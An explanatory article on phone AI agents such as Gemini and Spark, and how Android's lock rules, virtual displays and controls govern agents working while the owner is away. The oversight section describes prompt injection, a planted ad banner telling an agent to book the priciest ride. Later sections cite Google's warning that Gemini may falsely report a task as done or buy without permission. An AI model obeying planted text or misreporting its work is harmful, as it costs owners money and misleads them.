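# Phone agents that keep working while the screen is locked or the owner is away

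## What it means for a phone agent to work unattended

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a smartphone's owner by operating the phone's apps. The owner asks for something in ordinary language, such as a ride to the airport, and the agent opens the app, enters the destination and completes the other steps the owner would otherwise do by hand. Google announced this ability for its Gemini assistant in February 2026, at first for food, grocery and ride-hailing apps on a few Samsung and Pixel phones. In *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), Google promised an agent that works in the background and leaves the owner "free to keep using your phone", but added in a footnote, "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed."

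A phone agent works unattended when it acts while its owner is not watching it, whether or not the phone is locked. The owner may be answering email on the same phone or asleep with the phone in another room. Google appears to be preparing agents for locked phones, judging by unreleased code that Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) described in July.

### The working loop

Suppose the owner says "Book a ride to the airport", a request that Google itself offers as an example. The agent handles it in a loop. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives the loop in one line:

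$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here g is the owner's goal, o_t is what the agent observes on the screen at step t, m_t is what it retains from earlier steps, and a_t is the action it takes next. π is the model's way of choosing an action, and the tilde means the model draws that action from a range of likely ones, so the same screen can lead to different taps. For the airport ride, the agent first looks at the ride app's opening page and taps the destination field. That changes the screen, so the agent looks again before each new action. It types "airport", picks the right terminal from a list, and continues until it finishes or reaches a step it must leave to the owner.

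Most phone agents read the screen by taking screenshots, according to *PriMobiBench* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in such agents. Some also read the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons and text on a page. In *Controlling Android with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 150 lines of Python*, a programmer's demonstration, the model receives only the raw screenshot, locates each element and returns a position on a grid numbered from 0 to 999. These agents use screen automation, which means operating an app through its ordinary interface by reading the screen and sending taps, swipes and text. This requires nothing from the app's developer, but it leaves behind screenshots of whatever the app displayed along the way, which for a ride app could include the owner's home address.

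An agent can sometimes use an app without going through its screen. Android's AppFunctions let developers publish functions that an agent can call directly. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) gives the example of an owner who asks Gemini for pictures of a cat from Samsung Gallery. Gemini finds the right function, calls it and displays the photos in its own window, without opening the gallery app. A ride app could in principle offer a similar function that takes a pickup point and a destination and returns a booking. An owner supervising that booking would see only the request and the result, because the agent would make no taps.

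Speed can also make an agent hard to supervise, because an owner may find each step too quick to check but the whole task too slow to watch. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AOHP*, a research version of Android built for agents, observe that agents call tools faster than users can inspect the calls. A whole task can still take a long time, and when Google demonstrated an agent operating a phone in 2025, it ran parts of the video at double speed.

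### The virtual display

That 2025 demonstration used the phone's own screen. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) points out that an agent working this way ties up the phone, and that an incoming call, alarm or notification can interfere with its reading of the screen or its taps.

A virtual display removes the conflict. It is a screen that exists only in software, so an app can run on it without appearing on the phone's physical screen. The ride app draws its pages there as usual. The agent captures them as images and sends back taps and text, which Android delivers to the app as if the owner had entered them. Meanwhile, the owner can read the news on the physical screen. Google's *Android Computer Control*, the developers' guide to the framework that does this, compares the arrangement to casting an app to another device. The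 agent works within a session, a limited period in which the operating system lets it operate up to six named apps, one after another.

Android can copy the agent's display onto another virtual display, so the owner can still see what the agent is doing. The owner can also touch the copy, and Android translates those taps back to the original. Android Authority explains that the copy is useful because resizing the original might restart the app halfway through the booking.

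Zhao and colleagues use virtual displays for independent jobs and for jobs that involve a lot of waiting. A ride request, for example, may sit for minutes until a driver accepts it. The physical screen can be off during this time. Sargent's change to Android's code, *Keep VirtualDevice-created VirtualDisplays awake*, makes the system keep such displays awake for as long as they exist. Because an agent may be working while the phone is dark, the owner has to rely on an agent indicator, which is a sign that an agent is working, such as a notification chip or status icon.

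### Oversight, mistakes and planted instructions

Live oversight means watching an agent as it acts and being able to stop it or take over. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a web browser prototype that can show each step for five seconds before the agent takes it, and lets the user pause, resume or cancel. Gemini's version on the phone is simpler. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, an owner can open a live view of the virtual display, take control of the app, or stop the task.

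An activity log is a record of what an agent did that the owner can read afterwards. For the airport ride, a useful log would contain the pickup point, destination, type of car, price, and when the agent or the owner confirmed the booking. Such a record suits the way people delegate. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a design proposal with a desktop prototype, starts from the mismatch between a task that runs for minutes or hours and an owner who gives it a few seconds at a time. Its goal is for a returning owner to understand the current state without reading the full history. But the owner may not read the log until it is too late to cancel the ride.

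Whether that matters depends on the action. An irreversible action is one that the owner cannot easily undo, such as sending a message or completing a payment. Comparing fares is harmless, and so is typing the wrong terminal into a search box. Confirming the ride sends a driver and commits the owner's money, and although the owner can usually cancel, a late cancellation may carry a fee. A message to the driver cannot be taken back once the driver has read it. Designers of agents tend to put their checks before actions like these. Singh (2026) found in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* that Gemini leaves the final payment to the owner. Zhao and colleagues let their agent search for products freely but require explicit confirmation before it submits a purchase.

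An agent can do damage through an ordinary mistake, such as tapping the wrong button, or because someone has misled it. Prompt injection is text or images planted in content the agent reads to make it act against its owner's wishes. For example, the ride app might show an outside advertiser's banner containing an instruction to choose the most expensive car and confirm at once. The agent reads the banner in the same screenshot as the genuine buttons and may treat the instruction as part of its job. Google lists orders placed without confirmation, altered delivery addresses and unwanted messages among the possible results, and warns that the planted text may be visible to the agent but hidden from the owner. In that case, even an owner watching the live view would notice nothing until the wrong car appeared on the screen.

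### Four situations that people confuse

"Working in the background" can mean that an agent runs while its owner is looking at the phone, has it in a pocket with the screen off, or is on another continent. These situations differ a good deal in what the owner can see and how fast they can act.

In the mildest case, the owner asks for a ride and then switches to another app, such as a messaging app. Gemini keeps a live notification on the phone while it works, and the owner can stop the task from there or open the live view and take control with two taps. Stepping in takes a few seconds, but noticing the need to do so takes longer, because the owner doesn't have to look until the agent asks for something. Singh watched in a small window as Gemini looked up Uber fares to the airport, but he did so because the novelty fascinated him, and that fascination is unlikely to last through repeated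 bookings.

A phone's screen can be off while the phone is not locked. People use "locked" for two different conditions, which Google's developer reference page *KeyguardManager* distinguishes. The first is that the lock screen, which Android calls the keyguard, is covering the phone's contents. When the owner presses the power button, Android counts the lock screen as showing from the moment the display goes dark. The second is that the device itself is locked, meaning it needs a PIN, password, fingerprint or face before its contents can be used. A phone that opens with a swipe is not locked in this second sense, and neither is one that stays unlocked because it is near a trusted Bluetooth device or in a trusted place such as the owner's home. Google calls its function for checking the lock screen, isKeyguardLocked, "confusingly named", since it can return "true" for a phone that anyone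 could open.

When the phone is on the kitchen table with its screen off, the owner can't see the booking's progress. A sound or vibration may alert them, and they then need only wake the screen, swipe and stop the task, which takes seconds if the phone is within reach. Anyone else in the kitchen could also stop the task or take control of the booking.

Once a phone is locked, its owner must authenticate to use the apps. *Lock screen*, the Android Open Source Project's guidance for phone makers, states as a general rule that a locked device should conceal information on all its displays. This protects the owner's trips and addresses from a thief, but it also limits what the owner can learn at a glance, since a notification detailed enough for supervising a ride would also show a stranger where the owner is going. Unlocking with a fingerprint adds perhaps a second to the owner's response.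 The longer delay arises because people lock their phones when they put them away. Android has different rules for a session that is already running when the phone locks and for starting a new one. An assistant may also have its own limits. According to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*, Gemini can set a timer from the lock screen but asks the owner to unlock the phone before it deals with personal content.

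Finally, the owner may be away from the phone altogether, with a task that began by schedule or remote message. Whether the phone is locked then makes little difference to them. Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* describes tasks that start at a set time, when some condition is met, or when the owner forwards an email. Kellen (2026), in *Go Ahead and Text or Email With Gemini to Do Your Tasks*, reported in November that owners can also start them by text message. An owner might arrange for a car to the airport at five in the morning before every flight in their calendar. They would be asleep when the agent chose the terminal, and might see nothing until the notice that the job was done. Their response time is the time they take to wake, read the notice and reach a device from which they can intervene.

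### On the phone or in a data centre

Tasks of that last kind often do not run on the phone at all. An agent that runs on the phone uses the ride app installed there, which is already signed in to the owner's account. An agent that runs in its maker's data centre reaches outside services over the internet. Google's Spark, which Singh says is now called Gemini Tasks, runs in a data centre. It uses virtual machines, which are simulated computers on Google's servers, and can use a remote browser there, as Android Authority reported when Google released it. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) advertises that the agent keeps working "even when your laptop is closed or your phone is locked". Some of its jobs run for days, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Live gains agentic tasks, voice inbox control and personal intelligence* (2026).

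The distinction depends on where the app or browser runs. An agent on the phone may send screenshots to a server, where the model chooses the next tap, but the app still runs on the phone, so a booking in progress stops if Android ends the session. Locking the phone may not affect an agent that runs in a data centre. To stop that agent, the owner has to cancel the task through the maker's service, using another device if the phone is lost.

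Owners may not know whether their agent is operating an app's screen or using a direct connection to the service. Gemini uses a direct connection instead of screen automation whenever the connection can do the job, and Google lists the ride company Lyft among the services that owners can connect. The same spoken request for a ride to the airport could therefore lead to taps on a virtual display on the owner's phone or to an exchange between two companies' servers. A rule that stops agents when the phone locks would stop the taps but might not affect the exchange between servers.

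### Three views of what should happen at the lock

The dispute over locked phones is mostly about whether an agent running on the phone should continue a task its owner has approved after the phone locks. On one view, it should continue, because the owner authorised the task before putting the phone away, and delegation is worth little if the owner has to keep the phone awake. Others think the agent should stop, because a locked phone is the clearest sign that the owner can no longer see a mistake and halt it. A compromise is to let the agent continue under conditions, such as keeping to the apps the owner approved, leaving irreversible actions until the owner returns, and keeping an activity log the owner can check.

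## How the operating system treats an agent once the phone is locked

Android's Computer Control framework lets an agent operate apps on a virtual display. Under its current rules, an agent can't open a new session while the phone is locked, but it can continue an existing session if its maker has chosen a display that stays unlocked.

### How an assistant gets a session

Very few apps can use Computer Control, because it requires a permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, which Google reserves for assistants that the phone's manufacturer preinstalls. Android Authority, which examined the framework in a test version of Android 16 in October 2025, found that Android also checks the app's digital signature against a list of approved ones. An owner can't give this permission to an agent they downloaded.

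To start the airport booking, the assistant requests a session and names the apps it wants to operate. If the owner hasn't approved this before, Android shows a consent dialog. Komsiyski added this step to Android's code in *Enforce user consent for CC sessions* ("CC" stands for Computer Control). The assistant opens the dialog, but the dialog is part of Android. According to utzcoz, a developer who studied the source code in March 2026, the owner can choose Allow, Don't Allow or Always Allow.

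Once the owner chooses Always Allow, Android stops showing the consent dialog. In the code that utzcoz read, this choice appears to cover everything the assistant does through Computer Control. According to a May 2026 copy of Google's guide, the dialog appears the first time the assistant tries to operate a particular app. Either way, the owner may have consented weeks before an agent books a ride at five in the morning. Google describes this as consent to operate the named apps and doesn't mention continuing after the phone locks.

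The list of apps limits where the agent can go, and utzcoz found two versions of that limit in the code. The strict version lets only the named apps open on the virtual display. An older version lets any app open except the one that manages Android's permissions. If the agent mistakenly tapped a link from the ride app to a banking app, only the strict version would stop the banking app from opening. Neither version lets the agent reach the screens where it could approve new permissions for itself.

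After the request passes the remaining checks, Android creates the virtual display, along with a virtual touchscreen, keyboard and direction pad. It also turns off animations and hides the on-screen keyboard.

### The check for a locked phone

Android checks whether the phone is locked before it creates the display, and if so, the request fails with ERROR_DEVICE_LOCKED. Android's developers treat this failure as temporary, and they note in the code's documentation that assistant makers can repeat the request later. According to utzcoz, the check comes after the consent step, so it should also catch a phone that locks while the consent dialog is open.

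Android's first check used isKeyguardLocked, so it blocked a new session whenever the lock screen was showing. Komsiyski's *Check isDeviceLocked instead of isKeyguardLocked* replaced it with one that blocks the session only if the device itself is locked.

The change lets an agent start while the lock screen is showing, provided the phone opens with a swipe or a trusted device or place keeps it unlocked. Suppose the owner has made their home a trusted place, leaves the phone on the kitchen table and goes out to the garden. A ride task scheduled for half an hour later would have failed under the old check, but it can now start with nobody there to watch the agent.

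The change makes no difference to a phone that needs a PIN. Android still refuses to open a session on it.

### A display that stays unlocked

By default, a virtual device has the same lock state as the phone's physical screen, according to Android Open Source Project documentation. When the owner locks the phone, the ride app on the virtual display becomes inaccessible too. The project's code also includes a setting, off by default, that keeps the session's display always unlocked. If the assistant turns it on when requesting the session, the agent can keep tapping after the phone locks. Android Authority called this "a crucial feature for truly unattended control". The assistant's maker decides whether to use the setting.

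Always-unlocked displays existed before Computer Control. When the Android Open Source Project introduced them, it created a separate permission for them that only software signed with the operating system's own key can hold. It also restricted them to virtual displays outside the physical screen's display group, so unlocking the agent's display doesn't unlock the physical screen. A system setting can disable always-unlocked displays, even for apps that have the permission.

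Android's display software can already provide an unlocked display on a locked phone. A new display normally copies the phone's lock state, but a later correction, Lee's *Always initialize FLAG_ALWAYS_UNLOCKED DCs unlocked*, exempts displays that never lock. Lee's test locks the main display, creates a virtual one, and confirms that only the main display is locked. The check on new sessions still prevents an agent from starting on a locked phone, but it is only a few lines of code that Google could change.

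The display also has to stay awake. aospbooks' *CompanionDeviceManager and Virtual Devices*, a guide to Android's source, describes code that puts virtual devices to sleep when "lockdown" begins and can wake them when it ends. The guide describes lockdown as ordinary locking, but that seems inconsistent with a display designed to work on a locked phone. Android has a separate Lockdown option, which turns off fingerprint and face unlocking until the owner enters the PIN. If the code refers to that option, choosing it would pause the agent, but pressing the power button would not.

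### A task at 8:00, a lock at 8:01

Suppose that at 8:00, with the phone unlocked, the owner asks the agent to book the airport ride and taps Allow. The agent opens the ride app. According to utzcoz, Android waits two seconds after a tap, and three seconds after an app launch, before it signals that the page has settled. If the agent waits for every signal, it can make at most 28 taps in the first minute, even if the model takes no time to choose them, so the booking may well be unfinished when the owner locks the phone at 8:01.

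If the assistant asked for an always-unlocked display, the agent carries on with the booking. Otherwise the virtual display locks with the phone, and the agent loses access to the ride app. The session itself probably survives, because locking the phone isn't among the three ways utzcoz lists for a session to end: the assistant closes it, the assistant's process dies, or the system terminates it. The agent may therefore be able to resume after the owner unlocks the phone, though the fare could have changed by then.

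The list doesn't include a time limit either, although the system could enforce one because it can terminate a session. Google's *AppInteractionSession.LifecycleListener*, a reference page for Android version 37.2, describes sessions that the system closes when they reach a maximum duration. Those may be a separate kind of session, since the page doesn't connect them to Computer Control. Without such a limit, an agent that got stuck at 8:01 could still be trying to book the ride an hour later.

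Android refuses an assistant's request for a new session while the phone is locked. Choosing Always Allow doesn't change this, because it removes the consent dialog but not the lock check. The assistant can hold the task and try again after the owner unlocks the phone. If the owner asks through their earbuds at 8:05 to reorder last week's groceries, and this needs a new session, the shopping might not begin until 8:20, when the owner takes out the phone to read a message.

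If the phone had been unlocked at 8:05, the result would depend on how many sessions Android allows at once. Google's guide gave a limit of one in May 2026, so the groceries would have to wait for the ride. But utzcoz found a limit of five in the source code in March 2026. Android Open Source Project's *Primitive enforcement of session limit* introduced that number in 2025, with a note that developers should make it configurable. Google may have lowered the limit after March, or phones may use a tighter limit than the published code. The guide doesn't name an Android version, so we can't tell which release, if any, made the change. An assistant maker would be safer planning for one session.

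The lock check blocks new sessions, but a new task doesn't always need one. A session can cover up to six apps, and the assistant can launch any of them while the session is open. If the 8:00 session had included the grocery app as well as the ride app, the assistant could apparently have started the shopping in that session at 8:05, even with the phone locked. The checks that utzcoz describes limit a session to a set of apps, but not to the owner's request. An assistant's maker could add that restriction, but an owner can't assume that Android enforces it.

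### Two stricter rules

The Android Open Source Project tells phone makers that the locked state is "global for all displays" and that the power button should lock every internal and external screen. This is meant to stop an attacker who has the phone from extracting the owner's data through a second screen. Private displays are a partial exception because the lock screen doesn't appear on them, and the software that owns the display has to hide its contents.

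An always-unlocked display means the phone no longer has a single locked state, but this needn't expose anything to a thief. The ride app's pages go to the assistant, which the owner has already allowed to read them, and someone holding the phone can't see them unless software copies them to the physical screen. Gemini's live view copies them there when the owner asks to see progress. If an assistant opened such a view on a locked phone without first requiring a fingerprint or PIN, a thief could read the owner's home address and perhaps redirect the car. When an agent works on a locked phone, the lock's security therefore depends on how the assistant's maker protects the live view.

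The second rule concerns media projection, the Android feature that ordinary apps use to record or share the screen. A developer at Synaptics reported on the Google Issue Tracker that a test version of Android 15 QPR1, a quarterly update to Android 15, ends the capture as soon as the phone locks. The developer was using a Pixel 8 with an app that mirrors the phone to an external monitor. Android notified the app that capture had stopped and removed its virtual display, and the monitor went blank. Unlocking the phone didn't restore the picture. The app needed the owner's permission again, and Android's limits on background apps made it difficult to request.

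The same rule would interrupt an agent that relies on screen capture. According to Android Authority, Google's 2025 demonstration agent captured the screen through media projection and sent its taps through Android's accessibility interface. On a phone with the newer rule, it would have lost its view of the ride app at 8:01 and needed fresh permission to continue. The few preinstalled assistants that Google has approved to use Computer Control can avoid this interruption and keep seeing an app after the phone locks.

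The Synaptics developer proposed that Android pause the capture when the phone locks and resume it afterwards. A Google employee replied that media projection wasn't meant for this use, and pointed to a workaround that keeps the phone from locking. That may be acceptable for a monitor on the owner's desk, but an agent that used the workaround would leave the phone awake and unlocked. Anyone who picked it up could then use all the owner's apps, not just the one the agent needed. A drawback of stopping agents at the lock is that owners who want the job finished may stop locking their phones.

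### Agents that work by other routes

Some phone agents use an accessibility service instead of Computer Control. An accessibility service is a type of Android app intended for people with disabilities, but agents can use its ability to read the screen and perform taps. The owner has to enable it in the phone's settings, but it doesn't have to come from the manufacturer. An agent built this way usually operates the physical screen. When the phone locks at 8:01, the lock screen replaces the ride app, and the agent can't continue the booking until someone unlocks the phone.

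A debugging connection lets a program on a computer send commands to a phone. Developers use it to test apps, and hobbyists to build agents. In *Control an Android Phone with Gemini 3.5 Flash Computer Use*, Schmid runs the agent's script on a Mac and points it at an emulator, a simulated phone on the same computer. An emulator suits an experiment because it contains none of the owner's accounts unless the owner signs in. On a real phone, an approved debugging connection can remain open after the phone locks, but ordinary tap commands land on the lock screen. A script given the PIN could enter it, but the agent would then be working on an unlocked phone, with access to far more than the six apps of a Computer Control session.

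Apple lets developers set a lock rule for each action their apps offer to Siri and the Shortcuts app. Developers publish these actions through the App Intents framework, much as Android developers do with AppFunctions, and can choose one of three authentication policies for each. The first allows the action even when the device is locked. The second requires the owner to authenticate, and the third requires them to do so on the device that carries out the action. A ride company could let Siri check a fare on a locked iPhone but require authentication to book the car.

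Apple lets the developer, who knows what an action does, decide how much the lock restricts it. Android makes no such distinction within a Computer Control session. Once the session has an unlocked display, Android treats comparing fares and confirming a booking alike, as taps, so any extra check before the booking has to come from the assistant or the ride app. However, Apple's policies cover only the actions that developers have published, whereas Computer Control can operate apps whose developers have done nothing to prepare for it.

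### The code strings of July 2026

In July 2026 the website Nerd's Chalk found text for an unreleased feature in Android's Companion Device Manager, the component that pairs a phone with other devices such as watches. Android Authority confirmed the find. One piece of text describes "Screen automation" as letting an app see and operate other apps that the owner has allowed, "even if the screen is locked". Another is a prompt for the owner to confirm a PIN to pair the app with a device. The owner would be able to turn the features on or off in Android's settings.

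Android Authority took this to mean that owners will enter their PIN to approve a trusted app. The wording also fits a pairing code that appears on two devices, as with Bluetooth, because one message is for the side that starts the pairing and another is for the side that responds. Entering the phone's PIN would show that someone who can unlock the phone had agreed to the feature, whereas matching a code would show only that the two sides belonged to the same pairing. A pairing code might mean that Google intends an agent on one device to operate apps on another. Android Authority thought the feature could also come to Googlebooks, Google's new laptops.

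The strings are evidence that Google was preparing the feature, but Android Authority cautioned that such features may never reach the public. It is unclear whether Google has since released this one. In February, the Android Developers Blog (2026) promised to bring app automation to more phones with Android 17. In August, Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* still listed Computer Control as "an upcoming Android API". Gemini was already operating apps on some Pixel and Samsung phones, however, so that description is little help in dating the locked-phone feature.

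The text is also unclear about whether a paired app could start a task on a locked phone or only finish one. If it could only finish one, the feature might just add a consent screen for the always-unlocked display that already exists, which would still help owners because they would finally be asked about locking specifically. If it could start one, Google would have to make an exception to the locked-device check, and the 8:05 grocery order could go ahead with the phone still in the owner's pocket.

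## What current phone agents do when the owner looks away

Google has two agents that keep working when a phone's owner looks away. Gemini's screen automation operates apps on the phone and continues after the owner closes the chat, though Google doesn't say what happens to the task if the phone then locks. Gemini Spark runs in Google's data centres and can continue with the phone switched off. Google has also promised an agent indicator called Android Halo, but apparently hadn't released it by early December 2026.

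### Gemini's screen automation

In June 2026, Google offered screen automation on three Pixel 10 models in the United States and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States and South Korea. Financial Express' *Google November 2026 Pixel Drop* (2026) reported that background app tasks were live in the US, the UK and India, and described them as new to the Pixel 10. They can't have been entirely new, because Google had already listed Pixel 10 models in June. The November update may have included them in a larger package of features.

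When the owner asks for a ride to the airport, Gemini may first ask for details, such as the terminal. It may also show a plan, which the owner can change by typing a correction. The owner can then close the chat, and Gemini keeps working in the background.

While Gemini is operating an app, a notification chip stays at the top of the screen to show that an agent is working. According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, the owner can't dismiss it, even by accident. But the chip is only useful to someone looking at a lit screen, and Google doesn't mention whether it also appears on the lock screen.

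The owner can tap "View progress" in the notification or the chat to watch the app, and then "Take control" to operate it themselves. They can end the job with "Stop task", which takes one tap in the notification or two in the chat. If Gemini prepares an order and the owner never completes it, the items may stay in the app's cart.

Google's Gemini may hand the app over to the owner to enter passwords or payment details, sign in, create an account or finalise a transaction. It aims to ask for approval before taking some other sensitive steps itself, such as messaging the driver or changing a delivery address.

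Google is inconsistent about how firm these limits are. In *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a page in its online store, it promises that Gemini "never spends your money or finalizes a booking" before the owner taps to confirm. In its security announcement, it says only that Gemini "is designed to" require confirmation before purchases. On the help page, it lists buying something without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes and makes the owner responsible for the result. The help page is the most reliable of the three, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product.

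If the limits hold, Gemini can fill in the whole ride booking while the owner is in the shower, but no car will come until the owner taps to confirm. If the owner falls asleep first, the booking will still be ready to confirm when they wake up.

Google also warns that Gemini may report a task as done when it isn't. Someone watching the live view could see that the ride app was still waiting for confirmation. An owner who had put the phone away would have only Gemini's report, and might not find out until the ride failed to arrive.

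Google said in February that an automation begins with the owner's command and stops when the task is finished. The owner can set the permission for screen automation to "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". None of these settings allows screen automation only while the phone is unlocked. Google has promised separate switches for individual apps later in 2026.

Google's help page for screen automation doesn't mention locked phones. Android lets an assistant keep working after the phone locks if the assistant's maker has requested an always-unlocked display, but Google hasn't said whether Gemini requests one. In July, Android Authority confirmed code text about completing tasks on a locked device, which suggests that Google was at least preparing to ask owners about it. For now, owners can't count on locking the phone either to stop a task or to let it continue.

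### What Gemini may do from the lock screen

Gemini can already do many tasks on a locked phone without operating an app's screen. Those Google listed in March include answering general questions, giving directions, searching for hotels and flights, setting timers, controlling music and turning on the flashlight. Gemini can also control most smart home devices and create reminders and calendar events.

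Two settings control what Gemini can do while the phone is locked. "Use Gemini without unlocking" covers general questions, and "Allow calls and messages without unlocking" covers phone calls and texts. Gemini can also read and answer messages from notifications, but this additionally depends on the phone's own setting for sensitive notifications, according to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*.

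These rules make more sense as protection against a stranger who has picked up the phone than as a safeguard against irreversible actions. The owner must unlock the phone before Gemini reads the calendar, even though reading it changes nothing. Yet the owner can let Gemini send texts, which are irreversible, from a locked phone. A stranger could learn from the calendar when the owner will be away from home. They could also do harm with a text, which is presumably why Google made texting optional.

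The rules for lock-screen commands are a poor guide to how Google would treat an agent working on a locked phone. A command given at the lock screen may come from someone who doesn't have access to the phone. When the owner starts a ride booking and then locks the phone, the command has already come from someone with access, and the remaining danger is that Gemini makes a mistake nobody sees.

Google continues to exempt functions from the screen lock one at a time. GoogleWatchBlog's *Android Update* (2026), a German report on Android 17's December release, describes a new way to operate hearing aids without unlocking the phone. Google could exempt some kinds of app task in the same way, for example by allowing an agent to check a fare on a locked phone but not make a booking.

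Google's March list doesn't include screen automation. The list only gives examples, so the omission doesn't prove much, but Android won't open new Computer Control sessions on a locked phone, which should keep screen automation from starting. Owners may still be unsure what to expect, because "Hey Google" starts both screen automation and the lock-screen commands. For example, an owner might say "Hey Google, book a ride to the airport" to a locked phone. Gemini prefers a direct connection to the ride company if the owner has set one up, and that connection doesn't need a Computer Control session. Google doesn't explain whether Gemini would use it before the owner unlocks the phone.

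### Gemini Spark

Gemini Spark is built for tasks the owner doesn't watch. A task can start at a set time, when an email matching a filter arrives, or when there is news on a chosen topic. According to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*, an owner could have up to 50 active schedules and 15 tasks running at once in July.

More people may now be using Spark. In October, Engadget still told readers in *How to use Google Gemini to automate tasks* that they needed a subscription. In November, Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* that Google had stopped charging for an agent that can shop and call businesses, apparently Spark.

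Google says that Spark "keeps working even if your device is turned off", but Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says that schedules won't run if the owner's device is off. That statement is probably a mistake, or applies only to tasks that need the owner's own computer, because the same page says that tasks in Spark's remote browser can continue after the owner closes their device.

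A schedule in Spark can go wrong even if the agent makes no mistake on any screen. Each schedule keeps the time zone in which the owner created it, so a task set for 5 a.m. in New York will run at 10 a.m. local time if the owner flies to London, too late to book a ride for a dawn flight. Google also warns that start times are approximate, and that a schedule won't run if 15 tasks are already under way or the owner has reached their usage limit.

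When a task involves a website, Spark may use the Chrome browser on the owner's computer or a remote browser in the data centre. In the owner's Chrome, it can use sites where the owner is already signed in, but the computer has to stay awake. If the owner closes the laptop partway through, Spark may continue in the remote browser. Some owners may therefore think they have stopped Spark by closing the laptop when it is still working on the task.

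When a website asks for a sign-in, the remote browser has to wait for the owner, which gives the owner a chance to look at the task. Google saves the sign-in cookies from the remote browser for future sessions, so the next task on the same site may run without that pause. Owners can delete the saved data in Spark's settings.

Google has also made stopping Spark more complicated than it needs to be. When Spark is using the owner's Chrome, a "Stop" button in the browser's side panel ends the browsing but not necessarily the task. Gemini may then continue in the remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the whole task, the owner has to press a different "Stop" button, in Spark's text box. Someone who notices Spark ordering the wrong thing could easily press the first button and close the laptop, thinking they had cancelled the order.

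Google warns that owners may be unable to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline. This applies even to an owner holding the unlocked phone, such as a passenger on a flight without wifi.

Google's main protection is that Spark is designed to ask for confirmation before it sends messages, changes the owner's data, submits web forms or makes purchases. It also asks before every task that involves browsing the web. If the owner is asleep, a scheduled purchase should therefore wait until morning. Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks, which suggests that it doesn't expect the confirmations to catch everything.

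Owners can follow a task in a work panel, which shows Spark's completed, current and planned steps and the files it has read or changed. To reach the panel on a phone, according to Engadget, the owner opens Gemini's menu, chooses Spark and then Tasks, and taps a progress chip at the top of the task. The panel is more informative than the notification chip for screen automation, but the owner has to navigate to it.

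### Android Halo

Google's *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo* describes Halo, a small display at the top of the phone's screen that appears when an agent takes on a task or sends a message. Google intends it to help owners notice an agent's progress. Halo is supposed to work with Spark and other supported agents, so owners would be able to see on the phone that an agent is working in a data centre.

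Halo is also meant to let the owner send messages back to the agent. Android Authority reported in July that Sameer Samat, who runs Android at Google, called it a "dedicated location in the status bar" where an agent can post updates and get the owner's input. If an agent needed to know which terminal the owner wants, the owner could answer through Halo without leaving the app they were using. FutureFive's *Google previews Android Halo for AI agents on Android* (2026) quotes Samat as promising an interface that would let other companies' agents use Halo too.

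Samat said that Halo would launch later in 2026 with an update to Android 17. Halo was still missing from the test version that Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) examined at the end of August. That version had a new "Agents" page in the privacy settings for agents that can read information or take actions within apps, but the page was empty on Android Authority's phone.

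The finished update reached Pixel phones on 10 November. Mint's *Google rolls out Android 17 QPR2 for Pixel phones* lists the Agents page among the new features, but not Halo. Google's 1 December announcement, *4 new updates in the Android 17 December release* (Kilburn, 2026), covers new colour options, audio broadcasting and security tools. GoogleWatchBlog's longer account adds hearing aid controls, and Halo isn't among these four updates. Google could have released Halo separately, but it seems more likely that owners were still waiting for it.

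Halo may be of little use while the phone is locked, even after its release. Google has described it as a way to follow an agent while using another app, and its announcement doesn't cover the lock screen. Samat also spoke of a place where owners "can choose to keep tabs" on their tasks, so Halo may be easier to ignore than the chip that owners can't dismiss.

### Doubao and other phones

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released a phone agent in December 2025 as part of its Doubao assistant. It came on the nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE that ByteDance described as a technical preview. Doubao could carry out a task across several apps in the background while the owner used the phone for something else, but it left payments and identity checks to the owner.

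Within days, some owners had trouble signing in to WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and ByteDance removed Doubao's ability to operate it. ByteDance then announced limits on using the agent in banking and payment apps, in some competitive games, and to collect the rewards that apps offer for regular use. These limits depend on what the agent is used for and apply whether or not the owner is watching.

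Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones have the same Google screen automation as Pixels, with the same controls, and it is just as unclear how locking the phone affects it. Apple lets app developers decide, for each action they offer to Siri, whether it can run on a locked iPhone.

### Which differences Google chose

The table compares Google's products on the basis of its own pages from February to September 2026.

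| | Gemini screen automation | Gemini from the lock screen | Gemini Spark in the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | In apps on a virtual display on the phone | In the Gemini app on the phone | On Google's servers |
| Can it start while the phone is locked? | Not documented; Android refuses new sessions | Yes, for permitted requests | Yes, for scheduled tasks |
| Does it continue after the phone locks? | Not documented; Android allows it if the assistant requests an unlocked display | Yes, for permitted requests | Yes, even with the phone off |
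| What the owner sees | A chip they can't dismiss, and a live view | Gemini's response | A panel listing steps and files, and a view of the remote browser |
| How the owner stops it | "Stop task" in the notification or chat | By command for timers, alarms and music; otherwise not documented | "Stop" in Spark's text box; may be impossible offline |
| What it leaves to the owner | Passwords, payment details, signing in and the final transaction; approval of some messages and changes | Unlocking the phone for some personal content | Passwords and payment details; approval of purchases, messages, forms and data changes |

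Spark keeps working when the phone is off because it runs on Google's servers. Google didn't have to decide to let it continue after the phone locks, as it would with screen automation. An offline owner may be unable to stop Spark, because the command has to reach those servers. The owner can stop screen automation from the phone's notification, but they need to have the phone with them.

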